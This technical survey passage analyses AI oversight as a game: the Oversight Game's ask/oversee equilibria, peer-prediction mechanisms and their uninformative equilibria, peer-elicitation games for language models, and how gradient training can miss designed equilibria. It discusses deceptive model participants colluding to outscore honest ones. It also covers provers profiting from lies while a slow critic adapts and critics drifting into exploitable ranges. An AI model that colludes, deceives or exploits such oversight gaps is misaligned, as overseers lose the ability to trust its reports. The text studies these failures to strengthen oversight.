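### The Oversight Game

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) applies potential games to the supervision of an AI agent. At each step, a fixed, pretrained policy proposes an action. A control layer, called the agent, chooses either to play, which carries out the proposal, or to ask. At the same time, a human chooses to trust or to oversee. The human can replace the action or shut the system down only if the agent asks and the human oversees. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to study when an agent would defer voluntarily.

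Overman and Bayati assume that the interaction is a Markov potential game, meaning a potential game that unfolds over a sequence of situations. The agent's value is a shared potential Φ plus a term that depends only on the human's policy, and the human's value is Φ plus a term $U^H$ that depends only on the agent's policy. If the agent gains by switching from asking to playing in some situation, Φ must have risen, and the human's value changes by that rise plus any change in $U^H$. Their ask-burden assumption is that this switch never lowers $U^H$, so the human cannot lose when the agent gains by acting alone.

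The ask-burden assumption rules out cases in which the human benefits from being asked in ways Φ does not include, for instance by learning how the system works. Overman and Bayati treat both assumptions as requirements the designer should build in. The simplest way is to give the agent and the human the same reward. Their shared reward subtracts a large penalty for each unsafe action and small penalties for asking and overseeing.

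They also show that the guarantee weakens gradually if each side also has a small private reward. If that reward is at most κ per step and future rewards are discounted by a factor β, the human can lose at most $4\kappa/(1-\beta)$ when the agent gains by playing instead of asking. With κ = 0.1 and β = 0.99, the limit is 40. The penalty for an unsafe action in their simulation was 50, so even small private rewards could allow considerable harm.

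### Two equilibria in the same game

Among the policies that never allow an unsafe action, Overman and Bayati show that the one with the least costly oversight is stable, in the sense that neither side can reduce the cost alone while keeping play safe. This does not make it the only equilibrium. Using the costs from their simulation, suppose the fixed policy is about to take an action that is certainly unsafe. The shared reward in that step is:

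| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | −50 | −50.1 |
| Agent asks | −50.1 | −0.2 |

Asking and overseeing is a strict equilibrium, since either side would lose 49.9 by stopping. This is an advantage over the hidden-flaw game, in which a critic facing an honest prover earns the same wherever it checks. Here the fixed policy keeps proposing dangerous actions, so both sides still have a reason to deal with them.

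It is also a strict equilibrium for the agent to play and the human to trust. Asking achieves nothing if the human always trusts, and overseeing achieves nothing if the agent never asks. A larger penalty does not remove this equilibrium, because neither side can prevent the unsafe action alone. Theorems about potential games guarantee convergence to an equilibrium, but it may not be the safe one.

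With these costs, the agent gains by asking whenever the human oversees more than 0.2% of the time, and the human gains by overseeing whenever the agent asks more than 0.2% of the time. Learners who begin by trying both options about equally often should therefore find the safe equilibrium. An agent that almost never asks and a human who almost never oversees might not, because they could start at the unsafe equilibrium. Overman and Bayati designed the game partly to address humans who come to trust an agent too much, and those humans could start in this position.

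### What the simulations showed

Overman and Bayati first trained a policy to cross a small grid, then placed lava at three points on its usual route. The simulated human could recognise danger but did not know the way to the goal, and corrected the policy by choosing a safe action at random. The agent and the human then learned by separate policy gradients. Violations fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 training iterations, while intervention rates fell from about 50% to 28%. The agent learned to ask for oversight near the lava, and the human learned to provide it there.

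In another version the two sides had different costs, so the reward was no longer fully shared. Their intervention rates differed, but violations still fell to zero.

The researchers then used two language models with 30 billion parameters each, one as the agent and one as the human. They converted 144 tool-use tasks into small decision problems, most with two or three risky points. In one task, a user asks an assistant to give guests access to a smart lock without making clear which guests or for how long. The models trained on 114 tasks and were tested on the other 30. Across ten training runs, the averages were:

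| | Risky situations | Safe situations |
|---|---|---|
| Agent asks | 99.4% | 3.9% |
| Simulated human oversees | 99.8% | 2.7% |

The two models learned to coordinate without communicating, but their task was easier than real oversight. The designers had already decided which situations were risky and built the penalties into the reward, whereas a real overseer may not recognise the danger. No people took part, and the value a person places on safety and effort is unlikely to match the agent's reward exactly.

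## Peer prediction: truthful and uninformative equilibria

Peer prediction mechanisms pay people according to how their reports compare with other people's, so a designer can use them when nobody can check the right answer. An online course might use one to reward students for grading one another's essays, because two students who read the same essay tend to form similar opinions. But students can also agree without reading anything, so many of these mechanisms have uninformative equilibria alongside the truthful one.

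### Paying for matching reports

The simplest mechanism, output agreement, pays two graders 1 each if their reports match and nothing otherwise. Suppose each grader thinks an essay should pass (yes) or fail (no), both opinions are equally likely, and the two graders agree 80% of the time. Two truthful graders then earn 0.8 each on average, and two graders who always say yes earn 1 each. If one is truthful and the other always says yes, each earns 0.5 on average. Telling the truth and always saying yes are both strict equilibria, since in either case a grader who switches to the other strategy alone earns only 0.5.

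In a large population, let $x$ be the share of graders who are truthful, and suppose the rest always say yes. Under the replicator dynamics,

$$\dot x = x(1-x)(0.8x-0.5),$$

so truth spreads only if more than 62.5% of graders start out truthful. The starting points from which learning leads to an equilibrium are its basin of attraction. A strict equilibrium always has a basin, but the basin may be small.

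Uninformative graders can displace truthful ones only if they coordinate on the same answer. If "always yes" and "always no" are equally common, each earns 0.5, while truthful graders earn $0.5+0.3x$, where $x$ is their share of the population, and take over. But if one of the two uninformative strategies becomes more common than the other, its lead over the other grows.

### Subtracting agreement across tasks

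Graders who always say yes also match on unrelated essays. Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed a mechanism in 2013 that uses this. It takes the rate at which two graders match on the same essay and subtracts the rate at which they match on different essays. Truthful graders match on different essays half the time, so they earn 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Two graders who always say yes earn 1 − 1 = 0, and a mixed pair also earns 0. The replicator equation becomes

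$$\dot x = 0.3\,x^2(1-x),$$

and truth spreads from any mixed start. "Always yes" is still an equilibrium, but it is no longer strict, so ordinary learners do not return to it after a disturbance. Truth spreads slowly while it is rare, because truthful graders seldom meet. It takes about ten times as long to reach half the population from 1% as from 10%.

This calculation leaves out some strategies, such as all graders reversing their opinions or all reporting an irrelevant feature of the essay. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) gives the essay's first word as an example of such a feature. Suppose half of all essays begin with a vowel and graders say yes to exactly those.

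| Pair of graders | Output agreement | After the subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Both truthful | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| One truthful, one always yes | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both always yes | 1 | 0 |
| One truthful, one reverses | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| Both reverse | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| One truthful, one reports the first letter | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both report the first letter | 1 | 0.5 |

Against graders who report the first letter, truthful reporting again needs more than 62.5% of the population, as it did against "always yes" under output agreement, because the subtraction lowers all three relevant payoffs by the same 0.5.

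Reading an essay also takes effort. If that effort lowers a grader's payoff by 0.1, truthful graders get $0.3x-0.1$, and truthful grading spreads only if more than a third of graders start truthful. Shnayder and Parkes (2016), in *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, simulated several mechanisms on three million peer assessments from the edX course platform. They found that the gain from effort was relatively low in all of them, because graders often disagreed.

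### Basins of attraction in peer grading

Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes (2016), in *Measuring Performance Of Peer Prediction Mechanisms Using Replicator Dynamics*, compared mechanisms by the size of the basin of attraction of truthful reporting. They took 325,523 grades that students had given one another in 17 online courses and estimated how graders' opinions were correlated on each of 104 questions. For each question, they then simulated learning from 100 random mixtures of strategies and counted how often it converged to truthful reporting.

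In mechanisms that score one task at a time, the truthful equilibrium had a small basin of attraction. Jurca and Faltings's mechanism, which is one of these, pays nothing if all four graders of an essay agree, so "always yes" and "always no" are no longer equilibria. In the simulations, learning could still end very close to one or the other, in which case removing them as equilibria does not help much.

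Mechanisms that subtract the agreement between reports on different tasks did much better. With yes-or-no grades, learning led to truthful reporting from every mixed starting point. With more grades, students may gain by merging grades that they tend to confuse. In one test case, students often confuse the lowest two of three grades. A truthful pair would earn about 0.18, while a pair that reports both of those grades as the lowest would earn about 0.24, and learning leads to merging from almost any starting point.

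The correlated agreement mechanism removes this advantage by also paying when two reports give different grades that tend to occur together. It was among the most robust mechanisms in the simulations, but in such cases truthful reporting earns only as much as merging the grades. Shnayder and colleagues broke these ties in favour of truth by adding a tiny penalty for misreporting. They also left out reversed reports, which they considered unnatural.

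Experiments with people have had mixed results. In one that Shnayder and colleagues describe, workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk coordinated on an uninformative equilibrium. In another, simple payments encouraged effort and workers did not seem to coordinate, perhaps because there were many possible reports.

### Opinions that are finer than reports

So far each grader's opinion has been one of a few possible grades. Frongillo and colleagues show that output agreement does worse when opinions are finer. In their main example, each opinion is a number, the sum of a shared component and the grader's own error, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. Graders are supposed to pass essays above a threshold.

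Suppose the teacher sets the threshold at 0.1. A grader whose opinion is 0.11 is supposed to pass the essay, but high opinions are partly luck, so the other grader's opinion is probably closer to the average of 0. The chance that it exceeds 0.1 is only 48%, so the first grader gains by failing the essay. When such graders do this, the threshold in use rises to, say, 0.13, and graders just above that have the same incentive. Eventually everyone fails every essay. A threshold of exactly 0 is an equilibrium, but any small disturbance starts a similar drift. Truthful grading was a strict equilibrium in the first example only because no grader there was close to undecided.

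Subtracting agreement across tasks reverses the drift. With a threshold above 0, passes are rarer than fails, so less is subtracted when two graders pass the same essay. A grader whose opinion of an essay is just below the threshold therefore gains by passing it, and the threshold falls back to 0. The equilibrium there is stable and informative, but half of all essays pass, whatever standard the teacher wanted. Frongillo and colleagues find that in many cases the graders' opinions determine a single equilibrium of this kind. They propose asking for finer grades than the designer needs, such as low, medium and high, and then converting them to pass or fail, which makes more thresholds stable.

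### Agents that learn from past payments

In *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, Feng, Yu and Chen (2022) replace the large population with two agents who judge a long sequence of yes-or-no tasks. Each agent earns 1 if its report matches the other's on the current task, and loses 1 if it matches the other's report on the previous task. Before each task, an agent chooses to report its judgement truthfully, reverse it, or say yes or no regardless of it.

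Low regret does not ensure truthful reporting here. Suppose both agents say yes on odd-numbered tasks and no on even-numbered ones. Each agent's report always matches the other's report on the same task and never matches the other's report on the previous task, so both earn the maximum of 1 per task without examining any of the tasks. Any fixed choice would have earned about 0 on average, so neither agent has regret. Feng and colleagues prove that every mechanism whose payments depend on a fixed number of recent rounds fails for some pair of no-regret algorithms.

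A positive result holds when each agent chooses by a fixed rule that depends only on how much each option would have earned so far, such as multiplicative weights with a fixed learning rate. With probability one, both agents end up truthful or both end up reversing their signals.

The proof starts from the fact that the running total for always saying yes stays between −1 and 1, because a loss in the next round cancels each gain from matching the current report. The same holds for always saying no. The totals for truth and reversal add up to zero, so one of them is always at least zero, and an agent chooses that option at least a quarter of the time. If one agent has become truthful while the other reverses, both lose on average until one of them changes. Once both are truthful or both reverse, their payments reinforce that behavior.

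A designer can't tell from the reports alone whether agents are answering truthfully or all reversing their answers, but knowing whether yes or no is the more common truthful answer may be enough.

After Sergey Alexeev found a problem in the published theorem, the current version added the condition that the probability of choosing any other option must fall fast enough as the leading option's lead grows. Multiplicative weights meets this condition. The paper's simulations do not test the theorem, because the simulated judgements violate one of its assumptions and the measure of convergence also counts agreement on uninformative reports.

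### Peer elicitation games

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies peer prediction to language models. One model, the generator, answers questions, and several others, the discriminators, say whether each answer is correct. The mechanism divides a batch of at least four questions into two groups and compares each pair of discriminators on both groups. If both say "correct" $a$ times in a group, both say "incorrect" $d$ times, and they disagree $b$ times in one direction and $c$ times in the other, the pair's score for that group is $ad-bc$. The payment is the product of the pair's two scores. If a discriminator always says "correct", every pair that includes it scores zero.

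Let $\delta_i$ be the probability that discriminator $i$ says "correct" when it privately judges an answer correct, minus the probability that it says so when it judges the answer incorrect. It is 1 for truth, 0 for reports that ignore the judgement and −1 for complete reversal. Under the paper's assumptions, the expected payment is proportional to

$$\delta_i^2\sum_{j\ne i}c_{ij}\,\delta_j^2,$$

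where $c_{ij}$ is larger the more closely the private judgements of $i$ and $j$ are related. Truth is a dominant strategy, although complete reversal earns just as much.

The convergence theorem states that the discriminators' last iterates approach a unique, truthful equilibrium if the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. But the theorem restricts strategies to a small neighbourhood of truthful reporting, and the equilibrium is unique only there. It is also an equilibrium for every discriminator to always say "correct", because all of them then earn zero and none can gain by changing strategy alone.

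The proof also assumes that the game is strictly monotone, which roughly means that the players' payoff gradients lead back to the equilibrium. The paper tries to support this by assuming that payments are concave near truth, but the expression above is convex in $\delta_i$. Local convergence is still plausible, because any small step away from truth lowers the payment. The same expression implies that a discriminator with $\delta_i$ slightly below 0 would learn to reverse all its judgements, even if all the others were truthful.

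Chen and colleagues also assume that the discriminators' judgements are independent given the correct answer, because the models are run separately. But models run separately can still make the same mistakes. In the experiments, two of the three discriminators were Qwen models, and one of those was the same model as the generator.

The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly on four benchmarks.

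| Benchmark | Majority vote before | Best single discriminator before | Best rival method | Majority vote after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 84.2 | 90.4 | 88.6 | 91.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 70.7 | 82.9 | 78.0 | 87.0 |
| MMLU | 50.8 | 62.7 | 60.0 | 70.7 |
| GPQA | 9.2 | 17.4 | 18.1 | 22.5 |

Much of the improvement came from weaker discriminators catching up. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the two DeepSeek discriminators rose from 42% and 46% to about 69%, while the third, Qwen, rose from 63% to 68%. According to the paper's figures, Qwen started as the strongest on every benchmark except GPQA, although the text calls it the weakest at the start. GPQA questions have four options, so even the final score there is below the 25% expected from random guessing.

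The researchers did not change the models' weights. They extracted each model's answer probabilities and adjusted them for ten rounds, which took less than 20 seconds. The experiment shows that the procedure can combine several models' judgements into better answers, but it does not test whether training a network on these payments would make it truthful.

### Training on peer-prediction rewards

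Two papers from 2026 did train model weights. In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three small models answer mathematics questions in turn, each seeing the earlier answers. They scored each answer by how much it helped to predict the last one, then trained each model on its own answers. Average accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. However, answers with higher scores led to smaller weight updates, so the score did not reward informative answers.

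*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) used peer prediction as an actual reward. A separate language model, the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer before and after it is shown another participant's answer. The participant whose answer was shown is scored by the increase in log-probability. If everyone starts with the same beliefs about how answers are related, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher payoff. But learning may not reach the honest equilibrium. In the essay example, when reading subtracts 0.1 from a grader's payoff, each grader gets 0.2 if all are truthful and 0 if all always answer "yes", yet truthful grading dies out if fewer than a third of graders start truthful.

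The researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the answer in each pair with the higher peer-prediction score. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge worked less well. The researchers scored a fixed set of answers in advance, so participants did not keep adapting to one another as they would in a repeated game.

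A separate test gives some idea of the basins of attraction. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive participant scored lower than the honest ones, but when two or three were deceptive, they scored higher than the honest ones. Since the training method favours the highest-scoring answers, it would probably spread deception in such a group. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honesty generally earned a participant a higher score, however many others were deceptive. Qiu and colleagues have no theorem that covers collusion.

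The choice of expert therefore matters a great deal. In another test by Qiu and colleagues, the correlation between scores and correct answers was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. They suggest trying several experts on a small set of questions with known answers, so a designer still needs some ground truth to set up the mechanism.

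## How gradient training differs from the learning rules in the theorems

Most convergence theorems describe a learner that keeps a separate score for each strategy and finds out what every strategy would have earned, but a neural network does neither. Developers also add penalties, rescale rewards and stop training at a fixed time. Each of these differences can change whether play converges to a designed equilibrium, and some make convergence more likely.

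### Rare strategies

Suppose a learner has two strategies, and one always earns 0.5 more than the other. Let $x$ be the probability that the learner plays the better one, starting at 0.0001, and let the learning rate be 0.1. Multiplicative weights adds 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 to the log-odds, $\log\frac{x}{1-x}$, at every step. The log-odds start at −9.21 and equal 0 when $x$ is one half, so $x$ reaches one half in about 184 steps.

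Policy gradient multiplies each score's update by the strategy's own probability. The better strategy earns $0.5(1-x)$ more than the learner's average, so its score rises by $0.05x(1-x)$. The other score falls by the same amount, and the log-odds therefore rise by

$$0.1\,x(1-x)$$

per step. At the start this is only 0.00001. The probability itself grows at the rate $0.1x^2(1-x)^2$, so the number of steps from $x_0$ to one half is approximately

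$$\int_{x_0}^{1/2}\frac{dx}{0.1\,x^2(1-x)^2}=10\left[\frac1{x_0}-\frac1{1-x_0}+2\log\frac{1-x_0}{x_0}\right].$$

For $x_0=0.0001$ this is about 100,000.

| Starting probability | Multiplicative weights | Exact policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 92 steps | 1,080 steps |
| 0.0001 | 184 steps | 100,000 steps |
| 0.000001 | 276 steps | 10 million steps |

The formula is symmetric, so the probability of a strictly dominated strategy also takes 100,000 steps to fall from one half to 0.0001. If honesty is strictly dominant, training still converges to it, but much more slowly than the theorems about multiplicative weights suggest.

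The delay also affects protocols that need the critic to respond quickly. In the hidden-flaw game, suppose the critic has learned to check place 2 only once in 1,000 debates, and the prover starts hiding every flaw there. A critic that uses multiplicative weights takes 23 steps to reach the point where it checks place 2 half the time. At the same learning rate, a critic that uses policy gradient takes about 1,700 steps, and the prover profits from its lies during most of them.

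Hennes and colleagues found the same weakness in a version of matching pennies where the learner has a third action that always loses and the opponent switches from heads to tails after 40% of the rounds. The regret of policy gradient grew in proportion to the number of rounds, even when they tuned the learning rate separately for each length of game, while the regret of multiplicative weights stayed constant. By the time the opponent switched, the policy gradient learner had almost stopped playing tails, so its score for tails barely changed.

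They also found that average play under policy gradient does not approach the equilibrium in a biased version of rock-paper-scissors. A developer who relies on the theorem about average play and deploys a random checkpoint may therefore not get the guarantee. This problem does not appear in the hidden-flaw game, because averages over a cycle still match the equilibrium when each player has only two actions.

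### Removing the extra factor

The extra factor comes from the softmax function. Ordinary policy gradient asks how the weights θ affect each probability, and a rare action's probability hardly responds to its score. Hennes and colleagues' method, neural replicator dynamics (NeuRD), asks how the weights affect the score $y(a;\theta)$ itself:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\eta\sum_a \nabla_\theta\, y(a;\theta_t)\,[u_t(a)-\bar u_t].$$

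This method changes one line of code. If each action has its own adjustable score, it is identical to multiplicative weights, so it has the same regret guarantee. In a larger network, it corrects only the final step from scores to probabilities, and the actions still share weights.

Hennes and colleagues tested both methods with small networks on three card games, including two simplified forms of poker. They reversed the rewards twice during training to see how well the networks adapted. NeuRD got closer to equilibrium, and faster, in all three games. It was also less sensitive to the strength of the entropy regularization, which they had added because keeping an average of many networks was too complicated.

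The correction is harder to use when a learner sees only the reward for the action it took. A strategy with probability 0.0001 has a 37% chance of never appearing in 10,000 tries. When it does appear, policy gradient raises its log-odds by about 0.1 in the example, which makes it about 10% more likely. NeuRD has to divide the update by the strategy's probability, so the log-odds rise by 500 and the learner switches to that strategy completely, even if the reward was high only by luck.

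*Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) shows that this division cancels out in policy gradient but not in NeuRD, which therefore has noisier updates. The paper proposes a compromise based on implicit exploration, which adds a small constant to the probability before dividing. With a constant of 0.01, the jump of 500 would shrink to about 5.

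### Entropy bonuses and reference models

An entropy bonus rewards a learner for keeping its choices random. Like a KL penalty, it matters most when the learner's actions have the same expected payoff. This is the case for a critic facing an honest prover in version two of the hidden-flaw game, so $q$, the critic's chance of checking place 1, can drift out of the safe range of 1/3 to 2/3.

An entropy bonus gives the critic an incentive to stay in the range. When there are no flaws to find, the critic earns the largest bonus at $q=1/2$, where a flaw in either place lowers the prover's payoff by 0.5 on average. If a few lies push $q$ to 0.6, the bonus returns it to $1/2$ after the lies stop.

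A KL penalty can do the opposite. Suppose the reference model checks place 1 with probability 0.8, perhaps because it learned from reviews that mostly criticise the opening of a paper. The penalty draws the idle critic towards 0.8, where a flaw in place 2 earns the prover +0.4. Magnetic mirror descent, a learning rule that Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) describe in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, can show how quickly this happens:

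$$x_{t+1}=\arg\max_x\Big\{\sum_a x(a)u_t(a)-\alpha\,\text{KL}(x,r)-\frac1\eta\,\text{KL}(x,x_t)\Big\}.$$

Here $r$ is the reference strategy and $\alpha$ is the strength of the penalty. With $\alpha = \eta = 0.1$, a critic that starts at $q=1/2$ leaves the safe range after 70 updates.

The prover then begins to lie in place 2, and these lies pull the critic back. If only the critic has a penalty, play settles at $q=2/3$, where lying earns the prover as much as honesty. The critic stays there only if the prover lies often enough to offset the penalty, which means lying in a fraction $\alpha(\log 2)/3$ of debates. With α = 0.1, the prover lies in about 2.3% of debates and the critic misses two thirds of those lies. A weaker penalty reduces the lying but also lets the critic drift more easily.

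The last term in the formula, a KL penalty relative to the current strategy $x_t$, only limits the size of each step and does not change where play comes to rest.

Entropy bonuses also have a drawback. If the prover receives one too, it keeps lying occasionally because the bonus rewards varied behavior. At equilibrium, it lies in about 0.01% of debates when the bonus strength τ is 0.05, 1.3% when τ is 0.1 and 14% when τ is 0.2. These lies lose on average, and they give the critic continued practice at detecting lies.

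A language model that splits its probability evenly over words may not split it evenly over strategies. If a critic can express a check of place 1 in three ways and a check of place 2 in only one, choosing evenly among the four gives $q=0.75$. A flaw in place 2 then earns the prover +0.25, so the entropy bonus has moved the critic out of the safe range.

### Changing weights instead of strategies

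In a finite game, a player's expected payoff is linear in its own action probabilities. So if a dishonest debater would get a higher payoff by being honest, it would also get a slightly higher payoff by being honest in 1% of debates. But a small change to a network's weights may make every answer slightly less dishonest, and such answers may do worse than either a confident lie or the whole truth. Barnes and colleagues anticipated this problem for debate. Gradient training can then get stuck at the lie, even though switching to full honesty would give a higher payoff.

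Shared weights can also help, because a network that learns honesty on some questions may become more honest on others it has never tried. A strategy that is rare on one question can therefore become more common there without first being rewarded on that question.

Some games do not even have a local equilibrium, where neither player gains from a small change. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) gives the example $f(x,y)=\sin(x+y)$, where one player chooses $x$ to minimize $f$ and the other chooses $y$ to maximize it. The first player gains by moving at every peak, the second gains at every trough, and both gain everywhere else, so the game has no pure Nash equilibrium, local or global.

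Learning can also settle where a player would gain by deviating. Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018), in *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games*, describe a family of such games, which includes

$$f(x,y)=x^2+2xy+\tfrac12y^2,$$

again with $x$ chosen to make $f$ small and $y$ to make it large. Under gradient learning,

$$\dot x=-2x-2y,\qquad \dot y=2x+y,$$

and play converges to $x=y=0$ from every starting point. With $x$ at 0, however, the second player's payoff is $\tfrac12y^2$, so 0 is the worst choice of $y$ available. The second player stays there because of the first player's reaction. If $y$ rises a little, $x$ soon falls far enough to reverse the second player's gradient.

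If the second player were the estimator in prover–estimator debate, training would appear to have converged while the estimator was playing its worst reply. Making the estimator learn more than twice as fast as the prover makes this point unstable, which supports the advice to update the estimator more often.

Jin and colleagues prove that for any fixed ratio of the players' learning rates, some games have stable resting points that are not local equilibria under either order of play. This can happen when each player would gain by moving away but different weights hold each one in place.

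The best commitment for a leader may not be a resting point at all. In another of Jin and colleagues' examples, the leader chooses $x$ to minimise

$$f(x,y)=0.2xy-\cos y,$$

and the follower chooses $y$ to maximise it. If $y$ must lie between $-2\pi$ and $2\pi$, the leader's best choice is $x=0$, to which the follower has two equally good replies, $y=\pi$ and $y=-\pi$. But when the follower plays $\pi$, the leader's gradient favours a lower $x$, and when the follower plays $-\pi$, it favours a higher one. The leader keeps moving away from its best choice because its gradient takes account of only one reply at a time.

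### Missed equilibria and false attractors

Gradient learning can also avoid a genuine equilibrium. Suppose both players want to make

$$f(x,y)=\tfrac12x^2+2xy+\tfrac12y^2$$

as small as possible. At $x=y=0$, each player loses by moving alone, so the point is a strict Nash equilibrium. If one raises its number and the other lowers its own by the same amount, however, $f$ falls and both gain. Gradient learners leave the equilibrium in this direction unless they start exactly on the line $x=y$. Mazumdar and colleagues prove that gradient learners with random starting points almost never converge to equilibria of this kind, even if they start very close. Their experiments with linear–quadratic games, a standard test for learning with several agents, found many in which policy gradient avoids the global Nash equilibrium.

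In a zero-sum game, every local Nash equilibrium attracts nearby play if each player's payoff curves downwards there. But a mixed-strategy equilibrium in symmetric debate usually lacks this curvature.

*The limits of min-max optimization algorithms* (Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher, 2020) shows that a wide range of training methods can be drawn into attractors that contain no resting points. Once inside one, play keeps moving and is unlikely to reach an equilibrium elsewhere. The paper's examples have only two variables and are close to the linear games for which convergence is best understood.

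*On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization* (2020) constructs a game whose only resting point is a strict minimum of both players' losses. Outside a small disc, the game is identical to a second game, so learners can't infer anything about the equilibrium inside the disc from gradients outside it. Training may therefore never come near a good equilibrium, even if that equilibrium attracts nearby play.

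Apart from Mazumdar and colleagues' experiments, these results come from games that researchers built to produce a particular failure. They show that such failures can happen, but they don't measure how often they would happen in debate. Network weights also don't cause every failure, since learners who adjust their probabilities directly still fail in the game with a loop of equilibria that Milionis and colleagues studied.

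### One network in both roles

In self-play, one network often plays both sides. Its weights then receive the sum of two updates, one for each role, and in a zero-sum game these updates can cancel.

For example, suppose a network in version one of the hidden-flaw game has a single adjustable preference for place 1, which it uses both to hide flaws and to check for them. The prover and critic therefore choose place 1 with the same probability. If that probability is 0.9, the critic's update raises the preference, because most flaws are in place 1, and the prover's update lowers it by the same amount, so the network never changes. Yet the prover would earn +0.7 by always hiding the flaw in place 2.

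A network that receives its role as an input can avoid this problem. If each role also has its own adjustable preference, the false resting points disappear, and play near the equilibrium circles as it would with two separate networks. The prompt describes a language model's role, so complete cancellation is unlikely, but training can still be slow if the model treats the two roles in much the same way.

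### Rescaled and clipped rewards

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), one of the most common policy-gradient methods, estimates how much better each action did than expected. It usually normalises these estimates by subtracting their mean over a batch and dividing by their standard deviation. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant that developers use for language models, does this within each group of answers to the same question.

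Normalisation helps rare strategies. If one of 16 arguments earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the winner's normalised advantage is about 3.9. In the example with two strategies, normalisation over very large groups would reduce the 100,000 steps to about 1,000. Groups of 16 would need roughly 13,000 steps, because most of them would not contain the rare strategy. Part of the improvement comes from taking larger steps.

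The same rescaling can make an idle critic drift faster. If all its rewards are exactly equal, the critic does not change. But if noise makes the judge's scores vary by 0.01, dividing by the standard deviation produces full-sized updates.

Normalisation can also change the game. In prover–estimator debate, rewards grow from round to round. Normalising each round's rewards separately would remove this growth, and the estimator could again profit from spreading out a large lie. Normalising the total reward for a debate would preserve the relative sizes of the rounds' rewards.

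PPO also clips its updates. Once an action's probability has risen by a set proportion since the last batch, often 10% or 20%, its objective gives no further reward for raising it. With a limit of 10%, a strategy that starts at 0.0001 needs at least 90 batches to reach one half. Clipping mainly affects speed, as does the penalty relative to the current strategy in magnetic mirror descent. For language models, the limit applies to each token, or fragment of text. An argument of 100 tokens could therefore become up to $1.1^{100}$, or nearly 14,000, times as likely in one batch if every token started with a low enough probability.

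### Training that stops on a schedule

Developers usually decide in advance how long to train and often reduce the learning rate to zero by the end. The network then stops changing whether or not it has reached an equilibrium.

Suppose the learner with two strategies trains for 100,000 steps of exact policy gradient while its learning rate falls steadily from 0.1 to zero. The better strategy's probability rises only from 0.01% to about 0.02%, and the average reward rises by 0.00005. A developer could easily mistake the flat reward curve for convergence, although the learner could still gain almost 0.5 by switching to the better strategy.

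If play is cycling, a falling learning rate stops it at an arbitrary point in the cycle, so very small final updates do not mean that play is near equilibrium.

### Evidence that ordinary policy gradients can work

Despite these problems, Rudolph and colleagues found that ordinary policy-gradient methods did at least as well as algorithms designed for games with hidden information. They suspected that earlier comparisons had run the ordinary methods with poor settings.

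They tested seven algorithms on five games: a version of liar's dice, and four versions of tic-tac-toe and the board game Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. Each game has between 6 and 27 million distinct situations a player may face. The games are far larger than the usual test games, but small enough to calculate exploitability exactly, in about 30 to 90 seconds for most of them. Exploitability here is averaged over both sides of the game and ranges from 0 at equilibrium to 1 if the best opponent always wins.

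For every combination of algorithm and game, the researchers tried 50 settings with three random seeds each. They then reran the best five settings with ten new seeds each, so that the result would not depend on lucky runs. In total, they did 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each.

| Algorithm | Approach | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, PPG, magnetic mirror descent | Policy gradient with an entropy bonus | Best overall and roughly equal |
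| R-NaD | Policy gradient with a reference model that changes during training | Close in some games, usually worse |
| NFSP | Best replies to the average of past strategies | Close in some games, usually worse |
| PSRO | Best replies to an equilibrium mixture of past strategies | Mostly poor, with occasional successes in one game |
| ESCHER | Low regret at each decision | Poor in every game |

The entropy bonus seems to have been important. The best strengths were between 0.05 and 0.2, while the defaults in seven popular software libraries range from 0 to 0.01. A developer who kept those defaults might wrongly conclude that policy gradient does not work in such games. The three successful methods used one network for both players, so sharing weights did not prevent good results. PPO normalised its advantages and lowered its learning rate during training, but the researchers did not test the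 effect of either choice.

The results also suggest that removing the softmax factor is not essential. R-NaD builds on the NeuRD update, which removes it, yet usually did worse than PPO, though this is not a direct test because the algorithms differ in other ways. A network with random weights usually starts by giving every move a reasonable probability, and a strong entropy bonus keeps any move from becoming very rare. A language model may start with a far smaller probability of making a particular argument, so the slow start caused by the softmax factor could matter more in debate.

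Rudolph and colleagues stress that they have not proved their hypothesis. Four of their five games are similar, and they tested only one algorithm from each rival family, although dozens of variants exist. Preliminary experiments suggested that every algorithm would have kept improving after 10 million steps.

An algorithm can also outperform others without reaching equilibrium. Opponents trained to exploit the experiment's version of magnetic mirror descent gained about 0.14 per game in phantom tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in one version of Hex. Methods that store a separate strategy for every situation reduced exploitability to about 0.0004 and 0.001 in the same games. The prover–estimator example required training to come within 0.00004 of equilibrium. The games are too different for an exact comparison, but a result that counts as good in this experiment would fall far short of that requirement.

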